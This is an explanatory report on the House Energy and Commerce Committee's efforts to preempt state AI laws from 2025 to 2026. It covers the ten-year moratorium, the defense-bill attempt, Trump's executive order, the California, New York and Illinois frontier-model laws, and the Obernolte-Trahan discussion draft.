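# The House Energy and Commerce Committee and federal preemption of state AI laws after July 2025

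## What is federal preemption of state AI laws, and why does this committee lead on it?

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The United States has no general federal AI law, and since 2025 three states have passed their own safety laws for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several times to override state AI laws, through a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them, the annual defense bill, an executive order, and bills that House members negotiated in 2026. Congress had passed none of these proposals by December 2026. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce wrote the ten-year ban, and two of its members, one from each party, led the 2026 negotiations.

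### How Congress can displace state law

Congress's power to override state law comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". When a statute explicitly overrides state law, lawyers call it express preemption. Courts can also infer preemption from a statute. According to *Federal Preemption* (2019), a legal primer from the Congressional Research Service, they do so when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves no room for state law, when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when a state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Courts can infer preemption even when a statute has an express clause, so a federal AI law could override state rules that its clause never mentions.

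How much authority a state loses depends on the kind of federal rule. Suppose Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a dangerous malfunction, and one state already required a report within 72 hours.

If the 15 days are a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, the state keeps its 72-hour deadline. The federal rule overrides only a laxer state deadline, such as 30 days. The Clean Water Act similarly overrides weaker state pollution standards and leaves stricter ones in place, according to the public health law group ChangeLab Solutions. Duke University (2022) describes a floor as being drafted with an express override and a savings clause, which preserves stricter state laws.

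If the 15 days are a federal ceiling, a national standard that states may not exceed, the 72-hour rule is preempted and developers have 15 days everywhere. Here too, a court may infer a ceiling that Congress did not state. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a later edition of the same primer, lists conflict with a federal ceiling among the grounds on which the Supreme Court has set state law aside.

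Under a moratorium, by contrast, Congress forbids the states to enforce their deadlines and sets none of its own, so the developer need not report to anyone unless another law requires it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines preemption as Congress overriding state laws with national standards, but a moratorium overrides state laws without setting national standards. For that reason, Zweifel-Keegan called a moratorium a fallback in *Policy analysis*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Opponents of the 2025 version still called it preemption.

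### The committee and its members

AI falls under two Energy and Commerce subcommittees. The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade deals with consumer protection and has held the committee's hearings on AI regulation. The Subcommittee on Communications and Technology oversees federal broadband funding and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone, broadcast and internet networks. Grants give the federal government a kind of influence over states that ordinary regulation does not, because a state that wants the money has to accept the conditions attached to it. President Trump's December 2025 executive order took up this idea.

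Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, chairs the full committee. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sit on the commerce subcommittee. They were on opposite sides of a party-line fight in May 2025, but later wrote the Great American AI Act, the main House draft of 2026.

### The 2025 moratorium

That month the committee published its part of a large budget bill. One sentence provided that for ten years no state or locality "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The exceptions were written in nested double negatives, which Zweifel-Keegan untangled. The most important one spared generally applicable laws, which treat an AI system the same as any other system doing a comparable job. Fraud and civil rights statutes would probably have survived. Colorado's AI Act, which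 singles out high-risk AI systems, would not have, and neither would state rules on building large models. The ban would also have limited state privacy laws, because 19 states had comprehensive privacy statutes and most of those contained provisions specific to automated decisions.

The committee put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, while most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Under the Byrd rule, however, senators can strike provisions of a reconciliation bill that have little to do with the budget. The committee therefore placed the moratorium next to $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Guthrie defended the pairing by saying that the project needed guardrails to "protect against state-level AI laws that can jeopardize our technological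 leadership" (Politico, quoted in Bracy, *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*). The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures told the committee that the provision still broke the Byrd rule.

Democrats on the committee tried and failed to remove the ban, and the committee advanced it 29 to 24 in the early hours of May 14, 2025. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the ban out of the bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection but argues that the pressures to centralize authority over AI outlasted the vote. Events over the next year and a half support that argument.

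### Three state laws on frontier models

New York's legislature passed its frontier AI bill in June 2025, while Congress was debating the moratorium. California and Illinois followed, and the three laws share most of their text. Each covers frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

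The statutes target catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

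A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it measures and reduces those risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models, and report any "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone. These laws enforce disclosure with fines, but they don't require a developer to get a state's approval of a model's safety before releasing it.

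California's law came into force first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments brought it close to California's text. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the start dates in three client alerts, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

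| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
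| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In early December 2026, only California's law was in force. In Illinois, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state a year before the framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028. Some news coverage gives only the later date. All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

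The main new requirement in the Illinois law is a yearly audit. A large developer must hire an outside firm with no financial stake in the company to check its compliance with the law's framework and transparency rules, and must publish a redacted copy of the result. California and New York require a developer only to describe its use of outside evaluators.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that Congress should replace state AI rules with a single national standard. Companies build a model once and sell it nationwide, they say, so rules that differ from state to state raise costs and weaken American companies against Chinese competitors.

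Few dispute that developers build for a national market. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes from this that California, New York and Illinois have already set a de facto national standard, since a frontier developer will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40%. Supporters of preemption can fairly complain that letting a few large states in practice legislate for the other 47 weakens democratic accountability, while opponents can reply that developers don't need to make fifty versions of their products.

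The claim about costs is harder to assess. Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy researchers whose article Bracy quotes, warned of "a patchwork of conflicting and costly state and local regulatory policies". Trahan agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, even as she attacked the moratorium at a hearing a week after the committee's vote. For the frontier laws, the extra cost looks small. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. It will still have to file with three sets of officials and pay a share of the administrative costs in New York and Illinois, but this is a minor burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. A company can comply with all three laws by meeting the strictest rule unless their requirements conflict, and their reporting and framework duties do not. Cost is a stronger concern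 for the hundreds of other AI bills in state legislatures, on subjects such as hiring, lending and chatbots, because definitions vary and small firms may have to comply.

The urgency comes from competition with China. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the commerce subcommittee, opened that same hearing by warning that heavy regulation could hand leadership in AI to China, "which is close on our heels" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership*, 2026). His evidence was an analogy with Europe, whose AI Act he expected to chill innovation as its privacy law had. The analogy does not fit the state frontier laws well. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audits. CSIS, a Washington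 think tank, compared six state frontier bills in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the heaviest ones had failed, while those resembling existing industry practice had become law. Rules of that sort seem unlikely to make American companies lose their lead, and Bilirakis offered no estimate of the effect.

Even if every step of this argument holds, it supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. A federal floor would let states keep adding requirements above the national minimum, so state laws would still differ, and lasting uniformity would require a ceiling. A moratorium would also create a kind of uniformity, but only by leaving the whole country without AI-specific rules.

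This was the main objection in 2025. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called blanket moratoriums dangerous "in the absence of federal standards". A group of state lawmakers wrote that the ban would prevent them from acting even if AI caused measurable harm, and gave discriminatory lending as an example. That was a weak example, because a lending law that binds every lender would have fallen under the exception for generally applicable laws. Bilirakis made a similar point when he said that longstanding consumer laws already regulate AI. But those laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt. They do not require developers to assess catastrophic risks or report near misses to the government, and the moratorium would have blocked states from imposing such duties.

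Supporters also argued that the gap would be temporary. A spokesman for Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had signed his state's AI Act the year before, said that a moratorium would give Congress time to create "a true 50-state solution". Supporters pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access. That ban initially ran for three years, while the proposed AI moratorium would have run for ten, at a time when ChatGPT was two and a half years old. Trahan replied that Congress had failed to pass a national privacy law even while state laws piled up and businesses complained about them, and that a ban would relieve lawmakers of that pressure. The history of the privacy bill supports her argument.

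A newer objection is that the state frontier laws agree with one another, so Congress has little patchwork to fix. Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about this. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework", while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions fit the table above, because the laws have matching definitions and core duties but differ on audits.

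Supporters of preemption argue more persuasively that nothing requires states to keep their laws aligned. Illinois added its audit requirement within a year of California's law. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would make highly subjective judgments with no national standard to guide them. A pending Michigan bill would also require outside audits, but it would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing, a different test from the one in the three enacted laws. State laws could well continue to diverge in this way, and a federal ceiling would prevent that. It would also prevent states from enacting useful new rules, and the audit requirement may be one of them.

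Illinois and New York have left room for a federal rule. Illinois will treat a developer as compliant to the extent that it meets a designated federal standard, provided the standard includes incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. New York has a similar provision for incident reports alone. If Congress passed a law that strong, a developer could satisfy much of the state law by obeying the federal one, without Congress having to override state law.

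## Why did preemption stay out of the defense bill, and what did Trump's executive order do instead?

After the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025, House Republican leaders tried in November to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy bill that Congress passes each year. They gave up after about two weeks because too many members of both parties objected. On December 11, President Trump instead signed an executive order telling federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

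### The defense bill

Lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to the NDAA because they consider it must-pass legislation, as Lima-Strong (2025) explains in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*. A member who dislikes an addition can stop it only by opposing the whole defense bill. The Byrd rule, which had threatened the moratorium in the budget bill, does not apply to the NDAA, but the NDAA needs 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

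Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, disclosed the plan on November 17. "We're still looking at trying to do that," he told Punchbowl News, whose report is reprinted in Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025). Trump endorsed the idea the next evening. In a post quoted in Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), he called for "one Federal Standard" and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". But Quinlan and Punchbowl both described the House plan as a ban on state regulation, which would not have created a federal standard by itself.

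House leaders never published the text of the preemption measure. MacKenzie, in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, noted that they had not even released a summary. Both chambers had already passed versions of the NDAA without preemption language, so leaders would have had to add it while negotiators merged the two. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, describes the measure as another ten-year block, but its actual length and exceptions remain unknown without a text.

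Democrats objected quickly. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called the idea a "poison pill". On November 20, Senator Markey (2025) of Massachusetts urged Senate Democrats to commit to opposing the NDAA itself. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose any such language. In a letter of November 26, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, opposed both the defense bill language and a leaked draft of Trump's order.

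The Republican opponents included Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". According to Belanger, he also suggested the White House was working on a compromise that would let states regulate some areas.

Such a compromise might have attracted votes. Punchbowl reported that moderate Democrats and members of the California delegation were interested in a federal AI law that overrode state laws, as long as Congress did not suspend state regulation before setting a federal standard. Several conservative Republicans took the same position. But writing a federal standard would have taken far longer than the few weeks left, and the plan needed support from some of the members who had defeated the moratorium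 in July.

*Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported on December 1 that the White House was still pressing for preemption language but that congressional leaders would not let it stop the defense bill from passing. The next day, in remarks quoted by PYMNTS, Scalise conceded to reporters that the NDAA was a bill "that you have to build a separate coalition on" and that it "wasn't the best place for this to fit". The final text contained no preemption provision, so neither chamber voted on one.

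### The limits of an executive order

House leaders had asked Trump to hold off on his order while they tried to add preemption to the defense bill, according to a news report reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). He issued the order after that attempt failed.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law because it is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Under the Supremacy Clause, only the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties, and agency rules authorized by Congress override state law. State AI laws therefore stay enforceable until Congress or a court acts, as the law firm ZwillGen advised clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

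The order's wording, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reflects this limit. It calls on the administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" and presents the agencies' tasks as a way to check the most onerous state laws until that standard exists. Each task relies on powers the agency already had.

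### Lawsuits against the states

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department needs no new authority to sue, but it does need a legal ground for a judge to strike down a state law. Under the order, the task force could argue that a state law interferes with commerce between states in a way the Constitution forbids, that federal regulations already in force preempt it, or that it is illegal for some other reason.

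The preemption argument is weakened by the lack of a general federal AI law for state rules to conflict with. The commerce argument could apply to many more state laws, since nearly every AI developer sells across state lines. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sold in the state, even though most of the farms it affected were elsewhere. A state AI law would likewise not be invalid just because companies in other states had to change their products.

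Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on January 9, 2026. It had filed no lawsuits by March, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026), partly because the Commerce Department was expected under the order to first identify the laws to challenge. The Justice Department's two known filings since then are in cases that Elon Musk's company xAI started.

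The first case concerned Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order singles out. The act required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending and hiring. xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

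The department argued that Colorado's act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it forced companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between racial groups or between the sexes, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. The complaint did not discuss interstate effects, and the department's announcement did not mention the task force, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes. Even a complete victory on equal protection would have had little effect on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which do not address discrimination.

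Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, and xAI agreed to wait for the state's rulemaking before making that request. On May 14 Colorado enacted SB 26-189 to replace the act. Reform legislation was already days away when the Justice Department joined the federal lawsuit (Miami Herald, 2026), so the suit may have added pressure but did not start the process.

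The second case concerned a Minnesota law that forbids websites, apps and software from letting users "nudify" images of people with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views without joining the case. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry but took no position on whether the judge should block Minnesota's law.

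The judge let Minnesota enforce its law. According to AI Challenge Watch's case record, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, and xAI appealed that same day. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law's signing to sue, which undercut its claim of urgent harm. He did not address whether the law was likely to be constitutional, so the ruling gives almost no indication of how other state AI laws would fare.

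### The list of state laws and the broadband money

The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The department needs little legal authority for this, because a list changes nobody's rights. The list mattered because it would give the task force possible targets and determine which states lost broadband money. At a minimum, the department had to identify laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could have included the three frontier laws, which consist mostly of disclosure requirements.

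The department missed the deadline. It still had not published the list in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and it appears not to have done so since.

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion federal fund for state broadband projects. Cheaper construction plans had left about half of it unspent, and the leftover money is called non-deployment funds. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with laws on the list ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

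The department's legal power to withhold BEAD money over state AI laws is disputable. Congress controls federal spending, and the Supreme Court requires the conditions on a grant to be clear and to relate to the purpose of the program. Congress created BEAD to extend internet access, so a state that lost its share over an AI law could argue that the department had made up a condition Congress never set. The order seems written to meet this objection, because it requires the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects. That connection looks thin, since a rule about reporting AI accidents, for example, does not make it harder to lay cable.

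The department also missed the March 11 deadline for the notice setting these conditions. On June 30 Arielle Roth, who runs the program, told an Energy and Commerce subcommittee that guidance on roughly $20 billion would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September her agency directed part of the money to homes and businesses that still lacked service. It said further guidance was not coming right away, as Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. No state is known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law.

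The threat is still credible, because the administration has used the same program against other state rules. California had until November 1, 2026 to accept $1.4 billion for broadband construction, on terms that would stop it from enforcing state internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). The state took the money but disputed the conditions, saying it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its rules on basic telephone service (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). If even California would not turn down the money, poorer states would probably find an AI condition hard to refuse.

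The order also directed every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state could keep a conflicting AI law on the books but might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

### The two commissions

Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. No other tool in the order came as close to a federal ceiling, and the standard could have displaced much of what the frontier laws require. However, the FCC can preempt state law only in communications, the field Congress assigned to it, so it would have to persuade a court that AI models belong there. The question has not come up, because the FCC's 90-day deadline begins only when the Commerce Department publishes its list.

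The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, got further. Trump told it to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC issued a proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late.

The FTC (2026) argues that AI companies lead consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that deliberately steers its system toward an undisclosed goal deceives them. In the FTC's view, Colorado's law gives developers a reason to steer their systems this way because it makes them liable for discriminatory results when customers use those systems. The FTC concludes that the state is therefore pushing companies to do what federal law prohibits, and that federal law implicitly overrides such a statute wherever the two conflict.

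The proposal also suggests that companies may reduce their liability by prominently disclosing how they steer outputs, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). A developer could then comply with both Colorado's law and federal law by making that disclosure to its users. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, but that is harder to show. A policy statement does not bind courts, so a judge would have to accept the FTC's theory before any state law was preempted.

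It is unclear which Colorado law the FTC meant. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes the Colorado rules at the center of the dispute as already repealed, while Inside Privacy cites the statute the state enacted in May.

Some critics of the proposal want Congress to override state AI laws. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer agreed in the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) that differing state rules burden interstate commerce. But they warned that the FTC would end up policing what AI systems may say, and argued that the national framework is ultimately a job for Congress. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, raised a similar concern about speech in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, writing that the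 government must not become "the arbiter of truth". Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC had announced no final version by early December.

### How the states responded

The order did not stop states from passing frontier AI laws. The governors of New York and Illinois both signed theirs after Trump issued it.

Informal pressure may have achieved more than the administration's formal measures. Axios reported that the White House was calling legislators in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. Bills dropped after such calls leave no court record, so nobody knows how many laws the administration prevented this way, and its two court filings are not enough to judge the whole effort.

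### The White House framework of March 2026

Finally, the order told two Trump advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to draft a recommendation to Congress for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 8 barred them from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety, data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, and nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a state child safety law.

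The White House published the resulting framework on March 20, 2026. Axios described the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a plan. According to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*, states would keep their generally applicable laws, their zoning power over data centers, and control over their own purchases of AI. They could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for what other people do with their products.

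The ban on regulating development would probably have overridden most of the three frontier laws, which require reports even on models that developers use only internally. The rule about other people's conduct could have applied to laws like Minnesota's, which can make a company liable for an image that a user creates.

The framework offered little to replace the frontier laws. It asked Congress to strengthen protections for children and ensure that national security agencies could understand the risks of advanced models. But it opposed creating a new AI regulator, relying instead on existing agencies and "industry-led" standards, and warned against "open-ended liability". For the companies building the most capable models, the result would have been close to the 2025 moratorium. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said the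 framework would let companies launch harmful products "with no accountability". NetChoice, a technology industry group, praised its limited regulation.

The same day, Speaker Mike Johnson and Scalise endorsed the framework in a joint statement with three committee chairmen, Brett Guthrie (Energy and Commerce), Jim Jordan (Judiciary) and Brian Babin (Science, Space and Technology), urging Congress to "take action". A month later, House Republicans released data privacy bills and said they would take up AI next.

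## Which state laws would the Obernolte-Trahan draft have overridden?

In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but proposed few federal safety rules in their place. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. As a concession to opponents of preemption, the draft would also require the biggest developers to follow federal safety rules modeled on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

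### What each author gave up

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal rules in return. To win a Democratic partner, he accepted mandatory audits and let federal officials write binding rules for AI developers. This went against the White House framework, in which, as Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC*, the administration had told Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI. The draft gave the work to the Commerce Department and its existing testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

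Trahan had attacked the moratorium in 2025 but now accepted a ban on a whole category of state law. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), she wrote that she was moved to support the bill by Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing it.

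### The federal duties

Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, sorts companies by revenue. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A large frontier developer had more than $500 million. Both would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they released it. Only large frontier developers would also need a public safety framework and regular audits.

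The draft defines catastrophic risk almost the same way the state laws do, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage. Unlike the state laws, the draft does not require the harm to come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, so damage that built up over time could also count.

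A developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI. If the incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Incidents include loss of control of a model, theft of its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and any failure of its safeguards, even if nobody is hurt. New York and Illinois generally define incidents more narrowly but give developers only 72 hours to report them.

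The draft's audit requirements go well beyond state law. Illinois will require an audit every year, while the draft requires one every six months by a CAISI-licensed firm. The auditor would check whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If an audited model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the auditor only for willful misconduct.

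Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million, and each day it continued would count as another violation. Zweifel-Keegan considers this a vast increase over the state penalties, but the Future of Privacy Forum suggests it may be less stringent, since New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Which penalty is larger depends on how long the violation lasts. A developer that corrected a second offense within a day would risk less under the draft, but going a month without an auditor could cost it about $30 million.

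The draft authorizes $100 million a year for CAISI to do this work from fiscal 2027 through 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

The federal transparency rules, the audits and CAISI's new legal basis would expire along with preemption three years after enactment unless Congress renews them, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff also notes in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The whistleblower protections have no expiry date.

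The timing within those three years favors developers. States would lose their powers on the day the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor. California's current framework requirement could lapse many months before a federal one replaced it, and audits might take place during only two of the three years.

### How the preemption clause works

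The clause forbids states and localities from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines a model as the trained weights, which excludes the chatbot or hiring program that a company builds around them. But the clause covers models of every size. A state could not regulate how a startup trains a small medical model, even though none of the frontier duties would apply to the startup.

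Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment. It includes setting training goals, training the model, and evaluating whether it meets safety or capability thresholds for release. It also includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the developer of the new version.

Deployment means making a model available to use, copy or combine with other software. After deployment, states could regulate the "implementation, deployment, distribution, offering, or use" of any product that contains the model. They would also keep their generally applicable laws, such as civil rights and consumer privacy statutes, and people could still bring product liability suits.

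Trahan's office lists California's AB 2013 and part of SB 942 as laws the draft would "preempt", and the three state frontier laws as ones it would "federalize". Some reports named AB 1008 instead of SB 942. The draft does not distinguish between the two terms, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In both cases, states could no longer enforce their own rules on AI development. Similar federal duties would replace the frontier laws, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce those duties.

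### Four cases

AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models, is one of the clearest cases of a law the draft would have overridden, because training is central to the draft's definition of development. Trahan's office defends this by saying that transparency rules would then apply only at the frontier, sparing startups and open-source developers. But the federal transparency report does not have to cover training data, so the largest companies could also stop publishing these summaries.

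The draft would also clearly override most of SB 53, California's frontier law. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess a model's catastrophic risks, which is close to the draft's description of development. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override the similar Illinois law, but Trahan's office lists both that law and SB 53 among the laws to be federalized. A court might have to decide whether the draft overrides SB 53's rules on models already in use. California could argue that reporting an accident with a released model is a post-deployment activity. Developers could answer that Congress wanted "uniform Federal oversight", a phrase from the draft's findings, and that a second set of incident reports would defeat that purpose.

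The draft would almost certainly not override a rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Such a rule governs how a company offers a product to the public, and the company can comply by putting a notice on the screen without changing the model.

The hardest of the four is a rule requiring companies to test hiring software for bias before releasing it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that states could not require testing of models before release, and the draft's definition of development includes evaluating a model before deployment. But hiring software is a product that contains a model. If a vendor builds its software on another company's model without changing the weights, that model has already been deployed, so the state could probably require the test.

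If the vendor instead fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions, it becomes a developer, and the test might take place before its new model is deployed. A court would have to decide whether the state was regulating the model or the software around it, and whether a bias test is the kind of evaluation the draft covers. The state could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring employers to test the software before they use it. A rejected applicant could sue under civil rights law even without a testing rule.

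### The dispute over the clause's reach

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the clause would override far more than the frontier laws. No existing federal statute preempts laws "specifically regulating" something, so courts would have no direct precedent. Bullock expects them to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouse operations, and the court held that the sales ban in effect regulated those operations. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid preemption by banning the sale of models based on how they were trained.

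Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly preempt California's AB 2013 and some California privacy rules, the Colorado law that replaced that state's AI Act, and parts of a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He is less sure about child safety rules for chatbots. Those rules apply to the companies operating the chatbots, but some might be impossible to satisfy without retraining the model.

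*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, objects that Bullock repeatedly writes "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". The Texas and Colorado laws mainly regulate AI systems. An Idaho chatbot law that Bullock mentions can be met with filters, account settings and procedures for users in crisis. The essay accepts that parts of AB 2013 and a California rule on training automated decision tools arguably regulate model development, but it predicts that most state AI law would survive.

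The draft's wording supports the essay on Texas and Colorado, at least for companies that use a model without modifying it. But by stressing that few companies build cutting-edge models, the essay understates how many would count as developers. The clause covers anyone who fine-tunes a model, including many ordinary software companies.

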